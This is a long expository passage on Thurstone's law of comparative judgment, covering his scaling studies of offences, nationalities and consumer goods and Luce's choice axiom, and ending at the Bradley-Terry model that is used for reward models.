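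Case IV simplifies the arithmetic by replacing √(σ1² + σ2²) with 0.707(σ1 + σ2). This makes the equations linear and saves the experimenter a lot of hand calculation. If one dispersion is 1.5 times the other, the approximation is about 2 per cent too small.

In Case V the common dispersion is the unit, and the law shrinks to

S1 − S2 = 1.414 x12.

Only Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, fits the general formula, in which the same link function applies to every pair. That function is the cumulative normal curve, F(z) = Φ(z/√2). When dispersions are unequal, the divisor depends on the pair being compared. Thorndike had built his scales on the Case V equation without giving a theory for it. Thurstone thought the equation might be adequate for coarse scales of that kind, but he warned against assuming equal dispersions without testing the assumption.

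### Testing Case V with three specimens

Suppose a person prefers specimen B to specimen A in 69 per cent of trials, and specimen C to B in 84 per cent. The normal deviates are 0.496 and 0.994. Multiplying each by 1.414 puts B 0.70 units above A and C 1.41 units above B, so C is 2.11 units above A.

To work backwards from the distance between A and C, the experimenter divides 2.11 by 1.414, which gives a deviate of 1.49. If Case V is right, the normal curve then implies that the person should prefer C to A in about 93 per cent of trials.

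Only the frequency for the outer pair, A and C, can contradict the model. If the person preferred C to A in only 75 per cent of trials, the distance calculated from that pair would be 0.95 units, which is less than the distance between B and C alone. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone used the term "additive criterion" for the requirement that the distances add up.

The criterion needs a lot of data. With 100 trials for each pair, sampling error affects both the prediction and the observed frequency, so any result from about 86 to 100 preferences for C would be compatible with the model. Adding items helps because the number of checks rises quickly. Three items give three frequencies and two unknowns, which leaves one check. Thirteen items give 78 frequencies and 12 unknowns, which leaves 66 checks.

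Some of those frequencies should be given more weight than others, because a frequency near 1 gives an imprecise estimate of the distance. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* includes a formula for the weights. For the same number of judgments, a frequency of .55 gets almost nine times the weight of a frequency of .99.

### Equal frequencies with unequal distances

Thurstone used three handwriting specimens to show how unequal ambiguity defeats the rule of equally often noticed differences. Let specimen A have a dispersion of 1. Specimen B is 1.5 times as ambiguous as A, and specimen C is 1.5 times as ambiguous as B, so their dispersions are 1.5 and 2.25. Place B one of A's dispersions above A, and C one of B's dispersions above B. Then

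B − A = 1 and C − B = 1.5.

With uncorrelated impressions, the frequencies are

P(B,A) = Φ[1/√(1² + 1.5²)] = Φ(0.555) = .71

P(C,B) = Φ[1.5/√(1.5² + 2.25²)] = Φ(0.555) = .71.

The second difference is one and a half times as large as the first, but judges notice both equally often because the impressions on either side of the larger one are also one and a half times as spread out.

An experimenter who applied Case V to these frequencies would place B exactly midway between A and C. The additive criterion would hardly reveal the mistake, because Case V predicts that judges will prefer C to A in 86.6 per cent of comparisons and the true figure is 84.5 per cent. The experimenter would need about 2,600 judgments of each pair to detect that gap with reasonable confidence. A good fit in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the distances are right.

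The criterion works better when one item is much more ambiguous than its neighbours. In Thurstone's other example, specimens B and C have the same scale value, but C is far harder to judge. Suppose that A and B have dispersions of 1, C has a dispersion of 3, and both B and C lie 2 units above A. Judges will prefer B to A in 92 per cent of comparisons and C to A in only 74 per cent, but will split evenly between B and C. Under Case V, if judges split evenly between B and C, both should beat A equally often. This 18-percentage-point discrepancy would show up in a modest experiment.

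Unequal dispersions also mean that Weber's law can hold when Fechner's does not. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone made up an example with six stimuli, each 10 per cent stronger than the one before. Their scale values grow as the square of the stimulus, and their dispersions are about a fifth of the scale value. People would judge every neighbouring pair correctly 75 per cent of the time, so Weber's law holds. Fechner's law fails because the scale values don't grow as the logarithm of the stimulus. It also fails under Ekman's assumption about the jnd.

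Comparing stimuli two steps apart would hardly show which law is correct, because the predictions are so close. People should be right 91.1 per cent of the time if the scale is logarithmic and the dispersions are constant, and 90.7 per cent of the time if the scale follows the square and the dispersions grow with it.

### Estimating the dispersions

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone compared Case V with Case III on real choices. At a Chicago high school, 250 pupils were given a printed list of all 78 pairs of 13 nationalities and other groups, and underlined the group in each pair that they would rather associate with.

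Thurstone began with Case V, which gave Canadians a scale value of 0.97 and Spaniards one of −0.35. The difference of 1.32 implies that 82.5 per cent of the pupils should prefer Canadians, and 79.9 per cent did. Over all 78 pairs, the predicted and observed frequencies differed by 3.55 percentage points on average.

For Case III, Thurstone needed the dispersion of each group, which he estimated from how spread out its normal deviates were against the other groups. The frequencies for a more ambiguous group stay closer to one half, so its deviates are less spread out. For the English, the deviates had a standard deviation of 0.426, which gave a dispersion of about 1.31 times the average. With dispersions estimated this way, the average discrepancy fell to 2.49 percentage points.

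Case III has twelve more adjustable numbers than Case V, so some improvement was likely even if the dispersions were equal. But with 250 judges, sampling error alone produces average discrepancies of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points for frequencies between .50 and .90. Case V's average discrepancy was clearly larger than that, while Case III's was at most slightly larger. Case V also fitted worst for Jews, with an average discrepancy of 5.8 points, and Case III gave this group the largest dispersion. The pupils' attitudes evidently varied more towards Jews than towards any other group, which Case V cannot represent because it assumes equal dispersions.

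Thurstone recommended a simple graph for choosing between the two cases. It uses two items as standards and plots each remaining item's normal deviate from one standard against its deviate from the other. If the dispersions are equal, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of one, because changing the standard shifts every deviate by the same amount. The lines for the nationality data did not have that slope. He regarded the estimated dispersions as rough, but good enough to show their order of magnitude.

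### The dispersion as a unit

Fechner's followers usually used the jnd as their unit. Thurstone objected that a jnd is a physical unit, an amount of stimulus such as 4 grams. He proposed using the dispersion of one chosen item on the psychological scale instead. This unit does not depend on Weber's or Fechner's law, and it exists even when nobody can measure the items physically. He preferred it to the standard deviation of the differences between two impressions because that quantity mixes the dispersions of two items.

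When dispersions are equal, as in Case V, the change of unit has little practical effect. A difference that people detect 75 per cent of the time is always 0.95 dispersions, so a scale in Thorndike's units differs from one in Thurstone's only by a constant factor. When dispersions are unequal, a 75 per cent difference is a different distance for different pairs, so it cannot serve as a unit, but the dispersion of one specified item still can.

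The new unit measures only the distances between impressions. Thurstone denied that one impression could be two or three times as strong, beautiful or good as another, so his scale is an interval scale.

Because the unit is based on the dispersion of people's judgments, it also changes when they become more consistent. Thurstone thought that practice probably reduces dispersions without moving scale values. Two lights would look about as bright to a trained observer as to a novice, but the trained observer would confuse them less often. If two lights are 1 unit apart and each has a dispersion of 1, an observer picks the brighter one 76 per cent of the time. If practice halves both dispersions, this rises to 92 per cent, and Case V now places the lights 2 units apart because the unit is half as large.

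We cannot tell from the frequencies whether the lights moved apart or the scatter shrank. As with Thorndike's hurried teachers, the ratios between distances stay the same if every dispersion shrinks in the same proportion. But to compare a distance from one group of observers with a distance from another, we must also assume that both groups are equally consistent.

### Normality as a definition and as a hypothesis

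In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone wrote that the normal curve is not an assumption, because he defined the psychological scale as the spacing that makes the impressions of each item normally distributed. He also wrote that experiments could test this definition, which seems to conflict with making normality true by definition.

Both statements can be true, because they concern different numbers of items. With one item, an experimenter can always make the impressions form a normal curve by stretching some parts of an imaginary scale and compressing others. If the impressions were bunched at the low end with a long tail above, for example, compressing the upper part would remove the tail. These adjustments keep all impressions in the same order, so they change no judgment.

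A second item has to use the same stretched scale, but its impressions may not be normal there, so the claim that one spacing makes every item's impressions normal can be false. Thurstone wrote that the normal curve is "not blindly assumed", and he explicitly stated the further assumption that all items in a series produce distributions of the same form, though not of the same width.

Thurstone tested the normal curve by calculating the distance between two items several times, each time with a different third item as the standard. If the curve is right, the results should agree apart from sampling error. He had earlier tried a simpler plan that made distance directly or inversely proportional to frequency, and the results had not agreed. With the normal curve, they were nearly constant in several of his studies, though he acknowledged that the curve had failed for certain stimuli.

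He also maintained that a rectangular distribution, in which every impression within a fixed range is equally likely, leads to gross discrepancies. That depends on the distances involved. For the three specimens with neighbouring frequencies of .69 and .84, the rectangular distribution predicts .938 for the outer pair and the normal distribution .932, a difference that few experiments could detect. If both neighbouring frequencies are .90, the rectangular distribution predicts an outer frequency of exactly 1, because the two ranges no longer overlap, while the normal distribution predicts .995. In that case, a few contrary judgments in a thousand would be strong evidence against the rectangular distribution.

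Other curves are much harder to exclude. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that different distributions of the impressions can give identical choice probabilities for every pair, so even exact probabilities from paired comparisons do not generally identify the distribution. The normal curve seems to be the one important exception. If the impressions are independent and differ only in their scale values, no other distribution reproduces all of its predictions.

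That result concerns exact probabilities, but an experimenter has only counts. Yellott notes that Case V's predictions for pairs are almost the same as those of the logistic curve that Luce's choice axiom implies. For the three specimens, the logistic curve predicts .921 where the normal curve predicts .932. Thurstone hoped that experiments would single out the normal curve, and he thought this would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. Agreement with ordinary data supports a smooth curve of roughly normal shape, but cannot establish that the curve is exactly normal.

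### The observer's response rule

To turn two impressions into an answer, *A Law of Comparative Judgment* also assumes that the person calls the first item greater whenever its impression is higher, however slight the difference. Thurstone doubted that this rule was exactly right for very small differences, but he considered the problem "probably of minor importance". He planned a correction for judgments of "equal" and "doubtful" but otherwise set the matter aside.

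In the 1950s, psychologists developed signal detection theory, which gave the response rule a larger role. It assumes that people set a criterion, a level an impression must exceed before they give a particular answer. Luce discussed this correction in *Thurstone and sensory scaling* (1994).

The criterion matters most when people judge one item at a time. Suppose two listeners hear either a faint tone in noise or noise alone, equally often, and must say whether the tone was there. They discriminate equally well, since for both of them the average impressions of tone in noise and of noise alone are 1.5 standard deviations apart. One listener puts the criterion halfway between these averages and is right 77 per cent of the time. The other says "yes" more readily, with the criterion at the average impression of noise alone. This listener catches 93 per cent of the tones but also reports a tone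 on half the trials without one, and so is right only 72 per cent of the time.

People comparing two items can be biased towards the first or the second. Thurstone's rule predicts that two identical items will each be chosen half the time. In Urban's experiment and in Cattell and Fullerton's, people were biased towards the second weight, which does not fit that prediction.

The size of the error depends on the order in which the weights are presented. Suppose the distance between two weights is 0.5 standard deviations of the difference in impressions, and a bias towards the second weight adds 0.3. If the heavier weight always comes second, the observer chooses it 79 per cent of the time, and the experimenter infers a distance of 0.8. If it always comes first, the observer chooses it 58 per cent of the time, and the inferred distance is 0.2. Averaging the two inferred distances gives the correct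 value, 0.5. Averaging the two percentages first and then converting the result to a distance gives 0.48, slightly too short.

A constant bias does even less harm when every comparison weight is presented after the same standard. It adds 0.3 to each weight's deviate, so the distances among the comparison weights stay correct and only their distances from the standard are wrong. For these comparisons, Thurstone's judgment that the rule was unimportant is defensible if the experimenter controls the order.

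Balancing the order does not remove the effect of a criterion that varies from trial to trial. If this variation is independent of the impressions and has variance σc², the variance of the difference becomes σ1² + σ2² + σc². Adding half of σc² to the variance of each item's impressions would give the same total for every pair. Variation in the criterion therefore cannot be separated from variation in the impressions using choice frequencies, and an estimated discriminal dispersion may include both.

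## How Thurstone carried the method from sensations to values

Crimes and handwriting have no physical measure to check a scale against, so both the scale and its only test must come from the choice frequencies. Thurstone turned to such items while teaching psychophysics at Chicago because he found it more interesting to ask students about nationalities and offences than about weights. He wanted a theory that could reconstruct any choice frequency erased from a complete table.

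Thorndike's handwriting scale shows why the missing physical measure matters. Thurstone described it as an application of the rule of equally often noticed differences. But the version Thorndike (1910) presented first, for children in grades 5 to 8, treated two steps as equal if competent judges called them equal. He added that judges asked only which specimen was better would notice the steps in the upper part of this scale less often than those in its lowest third, so the two rules space the specimens differently. Thurstone's law could reconcile them if better handwriting is also more ambiguous, since larger dispersions make a step of the same size harder to notice. But an experimenter would have to infer that ambiguity from judgments too.

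### The seriousness of offences

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone built a scale for 19 offences, including vagrancy, bootlegging, forgery, arson and homicide. He gave 266 University of Chicago students a list of all 171 pairs and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each, guessing if necessary. He supplied definitions because some students in a preliminary trial had not known all the terms. No pair had more than five missing answers.

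Thurstone pointed out that scaling offences reverses the usual problem in psychophysics. An experimenter working with weights knows how heavy they are and wants to find out how finely people discriminate between them. When the items are offences, the experimenter knows neither their positions on the scale nor how finely people discriminate between them.

To place the offences, Thurstone assumed that the difference between two impressions had the same standard deviation for every pair, and he used this standard deviation as his unit. The distance between two offences is then the normal deviate of the choice frequency. For example, 75.4 per cent of the students thought forgery more serious than bootlegging, and this comparison alone puts forgery 0.69 units higher. He averaged each offence's distances from all the others to get its position, and set vagrancy, the least serious offence, at zero.

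On this scale, all four sex offences ranked as more serious than every property offence. Rape came first and homicide second, although 56 per cent of the students had judged homicide worse when comparing the two directly. Thurstone suggested that unreliable data might explain the reversal. If the students had really been evenly divided, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

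To test the scale, Thurstone dropped the assumption of equal dispersions and estimated a separate dispersion for each offence. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The law then gives

P(seduction, forgery) = Φ[(2.273 − 1.562)/√(0.438² + 0.613²)] = Φ(0.94) = .83.

The observed frequency was .82. With equal dispersions, the same scale values would have predicted only .76, so the close agreement for this pair depends on the estimated dispersions. Those estimates came from the same table of frequencies, so this tests how well the model summarises the data, not how well it predicts new judgments.

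Some of the other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. Thurstone thought a closer fit could not be expected from a sample of 266 students. The standard error for an evenly divided pair is about 3 points, so chance might produce one or two misses of 8 points among 171 pairs, but not many more. The model reduced 171 frequencies to 19 scale values and 19 dispersions with only modest errors.

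### Many judges instead of many trials

Urban's participants judged the same pair of weights many times, whereas Thurstone had each student judge each pair of offences once and counted students instead of repeated trials. AI developers make the same substitution when they pool the choices of many annotators.

The 75.4 per cent of students who thought forgery worse than bootlegging may each have been certain. About 201 of the 266 students might always choose forgery, and the other 65 always bootlegging. Or all 266 might waver, each with a 75.4 per cent chance of choosing forgery on any occasion. These two extremes give the same choice frequency and so the same distance of 0.69 units. They would differ only if Thurstone asked the question again, when about 63 per cent of the wavering students would repeat their first answer, compared with all of the certain ones.

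Most groups probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let D be the average difference in seriousness between two offences across the whole group. Let ω be the standard deviation of one person's momentary differences around that person's own average, and τ the standard deviation of those averages across people. If both follow normal curves, the group's choice frequency is

P = Φ[D/√(ω² + τ²)].

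Each student's confusion contributes a spread of ω to the judgments, and disagreement between students contributes a spread of τ. If the offences differ in seriousness by D = 1, with ω = 0.5 and τ = 1.37, a student with average views would choose the more serious offence 98 per cent of the time, but the group would choose it only 75.4 per cent of the time. The group's unit then mostly measures how much students disagree. An experimenter who tested only the average student would find the offences 2 units apart instead of 0.69, because that student's own inconsistency would set the unit.

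Thurstone called pooling students' judgments "a weak point in the argument". He defended it by arguing that the pattern of frequencies ruled out a rectangular distribution of judgments and that the scale reproduced the observed frequencies fairly well. Both points concern the shape of the pooled distribution, so they don't show whether its spread comes from confusion within each person or from disagreement between people.

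Applying the method to a group instead of one observer requires Case II's assumption that the group's impressions of each item follow a normal curve. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone thought this was probably true when each person lifts a weight once, but less certain when people judge handwriting or compositions. He considered the assumption safe if the group is "not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of a specimen.

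If the condition holds, the arithmetic of the law still works, but a discriminal dispersion no longer measures only how ambiguous an item is to one person. If the condition fails, even a distance of zero is hard to interpret, because a group splits evenly both when its members cannot tell two offences apart and when half of them think one is much more serious and half think the other is.

Pooling also affects the correlation between impressions, which is assumed in all five cases to be the same for every pair. With many judges, part of this correlation comes from lasting differences between people. A student who is severe about property crime will probably rate both forgery and counterfeiting as more serious than other students do, but not necessarily seduction. Suppose two pairs of offences are each 1 unit apart, and every dispersion is 1. If the correlation is zero for one pair and 0.8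 for the other, the offence higher on the scale will be chosen 76 per cent of the time in the first pair and 94 per cent in the second, and under Case V the second distance would come out as more than twice the first.

Thurstone later gave up part of the assumption that judgments follow a normal curve. In a collection of his papers, he wrote that one could hardly expect a group's liking for artichokes, oysters or corn bread to follow one. His laboratory was developing a method that assumed a normal curve only for each person's repeated judgments. The distribution across people is then measured rather than assumed, and may be skewed or have two peaks.

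### Preferences between nationalities

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone made the test harder by deliberately choosing a mixed group of students. He asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs that could be made from a list of 21. He used Case V, left out frequencies above .97 or below .03, which he considered too unreliable, and gave the rest equal weight.

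The scale reproduced the observed frequencies with an average error of 3.0 percentage points. Some of this error reflects instability in the data, because the form repeated 21 of the pairs and the group's frequencies differed by 1.9 points on average between the two sets of answers. Thurstone could also have used the repeated pairs to help separate confusion from disagreement by counting how many students changed their answers. He compared only the group's frequencies, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

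The fit was worst for Jews, with an average error of 6 points. About 15 per cent of the students were Jewish, and Thurstone thought that prejudice among the others might have given the attitudes two peaks, or at least an unusually large dispersion. His condition for Case II excludes this kind of split. The small average error across all 21 groups shows that the model can tolerate some violations, but it doesn't show that the condition held.

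Thurstone also proposed using the spread of the scale to measure tolerance. The 21 groups covered nearly six units. If another set of students' choices spread the groups over only three, he would conclude that those students were more tolerant, because their choices between groups would split closer to 50 per cent. But the choices would also split close to 50 per cent if the students formed two hostile factions with opposite prejudices, or if they answered carelessly.

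The wording of the question may change the spread too. Thurstone described a study in which Fred Eggan, later an anthropologist, gave five groups the same pairs of nationalities but asked each group a different question. One group said whom they would rather associate with, another whom they would prefer as a fellow student, and another whom they would rather have their sister marry. The choice frequencies looked quite different, but the order of the nationalities was essentially the same. Thurstone thought the wording probably had a large effect on the spread. If so, experimenters cannot compare scale distances from studies that ask different questions, even when the studies agree on the order.

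### Later studies of offences

The psychologist Clyde Coombs published a replication of the offences study in 1967. In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had 80 students compare every pair of ten offences, both by choosing the more serious one and by giving a graded ratio for how much more serious it was. The ratios correlated very highly with the choice frequencies. The choices fitted Thurstone's model extremely well, and the resulting scales resembled Thurstone's and Coombs's.

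When Borg looked at the students individually, he found that 69 per cent of the average data combined distinct subgroups, whose members divided the offences into sets they could not compare in seriousness. He concluded that the scale describes a regularity of the population. This weakens Thurstone's main defence of pooling, because the group data fitted the model well even though many individuals had no such scale.

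Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original 171 pairs and definitions to 260 college students. The new scale values correlated at 0.51 with those of 1927, so the old values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones, though Stone called the overall similarity remarkable. When Stone plotted the old values against the new, only bootlegging fell outside the 95 per cent limits. He found it understandable that students in the late 1920s, during Prohibition, had rated it as more serious. His chart also includes data from 1966, presumably Coombs's. Homicide is at the top in both later sets and vagrancy is at the bottom in all three, so the ends of the scale changed less than the middle.

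A scale can also show how opinions change over a few days. *The Effect of Motion Pictures on the Social Attitudes of High School Children* describes an experiment in Mendota, Illinois, a town of about 4,000 people. The 240 children, from grades 9 to 12, compared 13 offences in all 78 possible pairs. A week later they watched *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, and made the comparisons again.

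Gambling moved clearly towards the serious end of the scale. Linacre (2002), in *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF*, reanalysed the data with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The two models gave nearly the same scale, apart from its unit, and gambling's shift was far larger than its standard error.

The second scale also had 0.95 times the spread of the first. According to Linacre, Thurstone attributed this to boredom or indifference and multiplied the second set of values by 1.05 before comparing them. In the nationality study, he had been willing to interpret a narrower spread as tolerance. Choice frequencies do not distinguish these explanations. They also would not have shown a change if the film had made all 13 offences seem more serious by the same amount, because an interval scale records only the distances between them.

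Thurstone reported that in many of the experiments with films, only half of the effect had worn off after six months. These experiments took place in small towns, where children saw few films. In a similar experiment at a large Chicago high school, the effect was very slight.

### Hats, shoes and overcoats

Thurstone often discussed measurement with Henry Schultz, an economist at Chicago, who suggested that Thurstone apply experimental methods to utility. Thurstone published the resulting experiment in 1931. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes it as the first experiment on the economic theory of consumer choice.

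An indifference curve joins the combinations of two goods that a person values equally. To find such curves, Thurstone asked one woman to compare a starting combination, such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, with various others. On a graph of hats against shoes, he marked the combinations she preferred to the starting one with a plus and those she liked less with a minus. The indifference curve was the line that best separated the pluses from the minuses. She judged more than 200 combinations, and Thurstone disregarded some anomalous choices to keep the curves regular.

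He found that Fechner's logarithm fitted better than the other psychological formulas. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of hats and pairs of shoes, the curve is

k₁ log x₁ + k₂ log x₂ = constant.

The constants k₁ and k₂ show how much weight the woman gave to each good. If they are equal, the product x₁x₂ stays the same along a curve, so she would value 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes the same as 4 hats and 16 pairs. If k₁ is twice k₂, she would need a total of 32 pairs of shoes to make up for losing 4 of the 8 hats.

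Thurstone estimated the constants from four curves for hats and shoes and four for hats and overcoats. He then predicted the curves for shoes and overcoats, and found that they agreed satisfactorily with four curves obtained from a third set of choices. This was a better test than checking the fit to the data he had already used.

The curves were based on which combination she preferred, not how often she preferred it, so they do not measure utility by how often options are confused. They also do not establish Fechner's law for satisfaction, because any increasing function of the logarithmic formula, such as its exponential, gives exactly the same curves. To recover the logarithm, Thurstone also had to assume that the satisfaction from a combination of hats and shoes is the sum of the satisfaction from each.

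Economists objected mainly that the woman was choosing between imaginary goods. In 1942, W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman required real choices with real consequences, but doubted that these would work, because a person would need to make them over such a long period that her tastes might change. Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried to avoid this problem in 1951 by asking a class of 67 students to rank a few combinations of scrambled eggs and bacon. They drew a piece of an indifference map from each student and combined the pieces, assuming the students had similar tastes. As Moscati notes, some students given the same combinations ranked them differently. Rousseas and Hart had replaced one person's repeated choices with the choices of many people, as Thurstone had done for offences, and faced the same problem.

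### From scale values to predicted choices

In his 1945 paper "The Prediction of Choice", Thurstone reversed the usual procedure. He took the scale values and dispersions of the options as known and asked what people would choose.

Thurstone gave the example of two political candidates who are equally popular on average. Some voters adore the first and others hate him. The second has a narrow dispersion, because few voters feel strongly about her. In a two-way race, they should split the vote evenly. If a third candidate much like the second enters, the divisive candidate still gets half the votes, because the half of the electorate that likes him prefers him to both rivals. The other half divides between those two, giving them a quarter of the votes each.

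The figure of one half is a limit. If impressions are normal and uncorrelated, and the divisive candidate's dispersion is three times that of each rival, he gets 43 per cent and they get about 29 per cent each. With equal dispersions, each gets a third. Yet any two of these candidates would tie head to head, whatever their dispersions. Case V would place all three at the same point and predict an even split. Choices from larger sets can therefore reveal differences in dispersion that are hidden when only two equally popular items are compared.

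For this purpose, pooling people is an advantage. A party that wants to predict an election needs to know how much voters disagree, whether or not any one voter is confused. Thurstone made a similar point about a shop with room for only a few necktie designs. The shop should stock the most popular design, set aside the customers who chose it, add the remaining customers' favourite, and repeat. Fewer customers would then find nothing they liked than if the shop stocked the designs with the highest average popularity.

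Thurstone tested the approach with food. Several hundred men rated 40 foods by choosing among nine phrases that expressed degrees of liking or dislike, and said which item they would choose from each of 16 menus. Thurstone used the ratings to make 56 predictions of the proportion who would choose an item. The largest error was between 3 and 4 percentage points, except on a menu that offered only roast beef and fried chicken, where it was 8 points. Most men had put both foods in the top two categories, so the ratings were probably too coarse to separate them. The menu choices were hypothetical, but Thurstone had not used them to construct the scale.

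### A true zero for gifts

Thurstone's comparisons gave the distances between values but not the point at which an item was worth nothing. In the 1950s he tried to find this point, which he called the rational origin. He asked several hundred people to choose between birthday presents, sometimes one against another and sometimes a pair against a single present. Thurstone and Lyle Jones published the work in 1957.

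The method depends on the assumption that the value of two gifts together is the sum of their separate values. Let s(A), s(B) and s(AB) be the scale values of gift A, gift B and the pair, all measured from the same arbitrary zero. To turn them into true values, an experimenter must add some unknown constant c to each. Additivity then requires

s(AB) + c = [s(A) + c] + [s(B) + c],

which gives

c = s(AB) − s(A) − s(B).

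If A is at 0, B at 1 and the pair at 3, then c is 2, so the true values are 2, 3 and 5, and B is worth one and a half times as much as A. One pair is enough to find c. Each further pair gives another estimate, and if the estimates disagree by more than sampling error, the values do not simply add.

A true zero makes utility a ratio scale, so it makes sense to call one gift twice as valuable as another. The zero also separates things people want from things they would rather do without. Thurstone suggested treating a purchase as the sum of the object's positive utility and the negative utility of its price. An interval scale could show which of two purchases a person prefers, but it takes a zero to show whether either is better than buying nothing. If utilities add, an experimenter could predict the value of a new combination from the values of its parts.

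But the values of gifts do not always add up. A second dictionary is worth less than the first, and a record player is worth more to someone who also receives records. Thurstone assumed that diminishing returns would be too small to notice among four or five different objects. In *Measurement of Subjective Values*, Gulliksen (1955) tested additivity against three alternatives: a square-root law, a logarithmic law and a negative exponential law. He used each to predict people's preferences for combinations of foods from their preferences for the separate foods. The negative exponential law, a form of diminishing returns, fitted best, but not markedly better than the others.

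Laws that fit almost equally well can still imply very different zeros. In the example above, suppose that the squares of the values add instead of the values themselves. The constant c must then satisfy

(3 + c)² = c² + (1 + c)²,

so c is about 5.46 instead of 2. B is now worth only 1.18 times as much as A, although every distance on the original scale is the same. The zero is therefore only as secure as the rule for combining values.

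A later experiment supported Thurstone's zero without using pairs of gifts. In *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960) offered people choices between lotteries for four of the same birthday presents, and measured each gift's utility relative to receiving nothing. The lotteries gave the same zero and unit as the earlier choices between single gifts and pairs. Inferring values from lotteries requires a separate assumption about how people weigh a gift against the chance of winning it, so the agreement makes it less likely that the zero resulted only from adding gifts together. But the experiment covers only four presents, and the values are still group averages, so a gift with twice the average value of another may be worth less than the other to many people in the group.

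## How Luce's choice axiom yields a scale

In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, Luce derived a scale without assuming anything about impressions. He started from how a person's choices from a large set of options relate to the same person's choices from a smaller one, which an experimenter can measure by counting choices. Thurstone's law, by contrast, turns a choice frequency into a distance only after the experimenter has assumed how impressions vary, and nobody can observe an impression.

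### The axiom and its restriction

Let P(x from T) be the probability that a person chooses x from the set of options T. Let P(S from T) be the probability that the choice falls in S, a smaller set inside T. In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan restates Luce's 1959 axiom, which has two parts.

The main part applies when the person discriminates imperfectly between every two options in T, so that no option beats another every time. For any set R inside S,

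P(R from T) = P(R from S) × P(S from T).

For example, suppose someone orders fish 40 per cent of the time from a full menu, and orders sole half the time when the menu has only fish. This person should order sole from the full menu 20 per cent of the time.

The other part applies when the person never chooses some option x over another option y. Removing x from T then leaves the probabilities of all the other choices unchanged. One of Luce's examples is a gamble x that offers the same prize as y with a smaller chance of winning.

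Luce observed that people often narrow down their options in stages. He expected the result of a complex decision to depend on how the person grouped the options (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). He proposed the axiom for simple decisions, in which the grouping should make no difference.

The axiom is often stated in terms of odds. If S contains only a and b, the equation gives P(a from T) = P(a,b) × P(S from T) and P(b from T) = P(b,a) × P(S from T). Dividing one by the other gives

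P(a from T)/P(b from T) = P(a,b)/P(b,a).

The odds of choosing a over b are therefore the same whatever else is available. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves the converse, so constant odds and the product equation are equivalent.

Luce had published the product equation in 1957 without restricting it to imperfect discrimination. In that form it conflicts with ordinary results from psychophysics. Suppose a person sometimes confuses weights of 100 and 110 grams, and sometimes 110 and 120, but never judges 100 grams heavier than 120. When asked for the heaviest of the three, this person can therefore never pick 100 grams. But 100 grams is sometimes judged heavier than 110, so by constant odds 110 grams could not be picked either. The person would then have to pick 120 grams every time, which constant odds also rule out, because 110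 grams is sometimes judged heavier than 120. The unrestricted equation therefore has no solution for these weights. Under the 1959 axiom, the experimenter removes the 100-gram weight and applies the equation to the other two.

In practice it is hard to know when the restriction applies. Luce recognised that an option may go unchosen only because the experimenter ran too few trials.

### A strength for every option

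When the person discriminates imperfectly between all the options, the axiom gives each option x a positive number v(x), its strength, such that

P(x from S) = v(x)/(sum of v(y) over all y in S).

The proof takes three steps. Let T be the full set of options.

1. Every option has some chance of being chosen from T. If P(x from T) were zero, the axiom would give 0 = P(x,y) × P(y from T) for every other option y. Since P(x,y) is not zero, P(y from T) would have to be. No option would then ever be chosen, which is impossible.
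2. Set v(x) = P(x from T). The axiom gives P(x from S) = P(x from T)/P(S from T), and P(S from T) is the sum of the strengths in S. This is the formula above.
3. If another set of strengths w also satisfies the formula, then v(x) = P(x from T) = w(x)/(sum of w over T). The sum is the same for every option, so v and w differ only by a constant factor.

Suppose options a, b and c have strengths of 4.5, 1.5 and 1. A person choosing from all three picks a with probability 4.5/7, or .643, b with probability .214 and c with probability .143. If c is no longer available, the probabilities of a and b become .75 and .25. In both cases the odds of a over b are 3 to 1.

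Only the unit of v is arbitrary, so v is a ratio scale. This property attracted researchers outside psychology. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974) argued in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige* that earlier prestige scales were essentially arbitrary, and proposed the axiom as the basis for a ratio scale.

But the ratios depend on how the formula is written. If we square every strength and put the square roots of the new numbers in the formula, the probabilities stay the same, but a ratio of 3 becomes 9. A strength ratio of 3 in the original formula means that the odds are 3 to 1, but it does not show that one occupation has three times as much prestige as another.

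The scale can also compare the strengths of options that the person never confuses. Suppose the person always chooses z over x, but chooses y over x in 90 per cent of trials and z over y in 90 per cent. The odds are 9 to 1 at each step, so z has 81 times the strength of x. Luce proved a result of this kind under two further conditions, one on transitivity and one requiring a finite chain of imperfectly discriminated options between x and z. By the formula, z would beat x in 98.8 per cent of trials rather than all of them, so Luce's result applies the formula only to sets in which the person discriminates imperfectly between every pair.

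### The Bradley-Terry model

With only two options, the formula becomes

P(a,b) = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)).

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced this model in the late 1920s in work on chess. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. AI developers commonly train reward models on comparisons using a loss function derived from it.

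The model fits the general formula for choice probabilities once strengths are replaced by their logarithms. Let u(a) = log v(a), using natural logarithms. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v(a) gives

P(a,b) = 1/(1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

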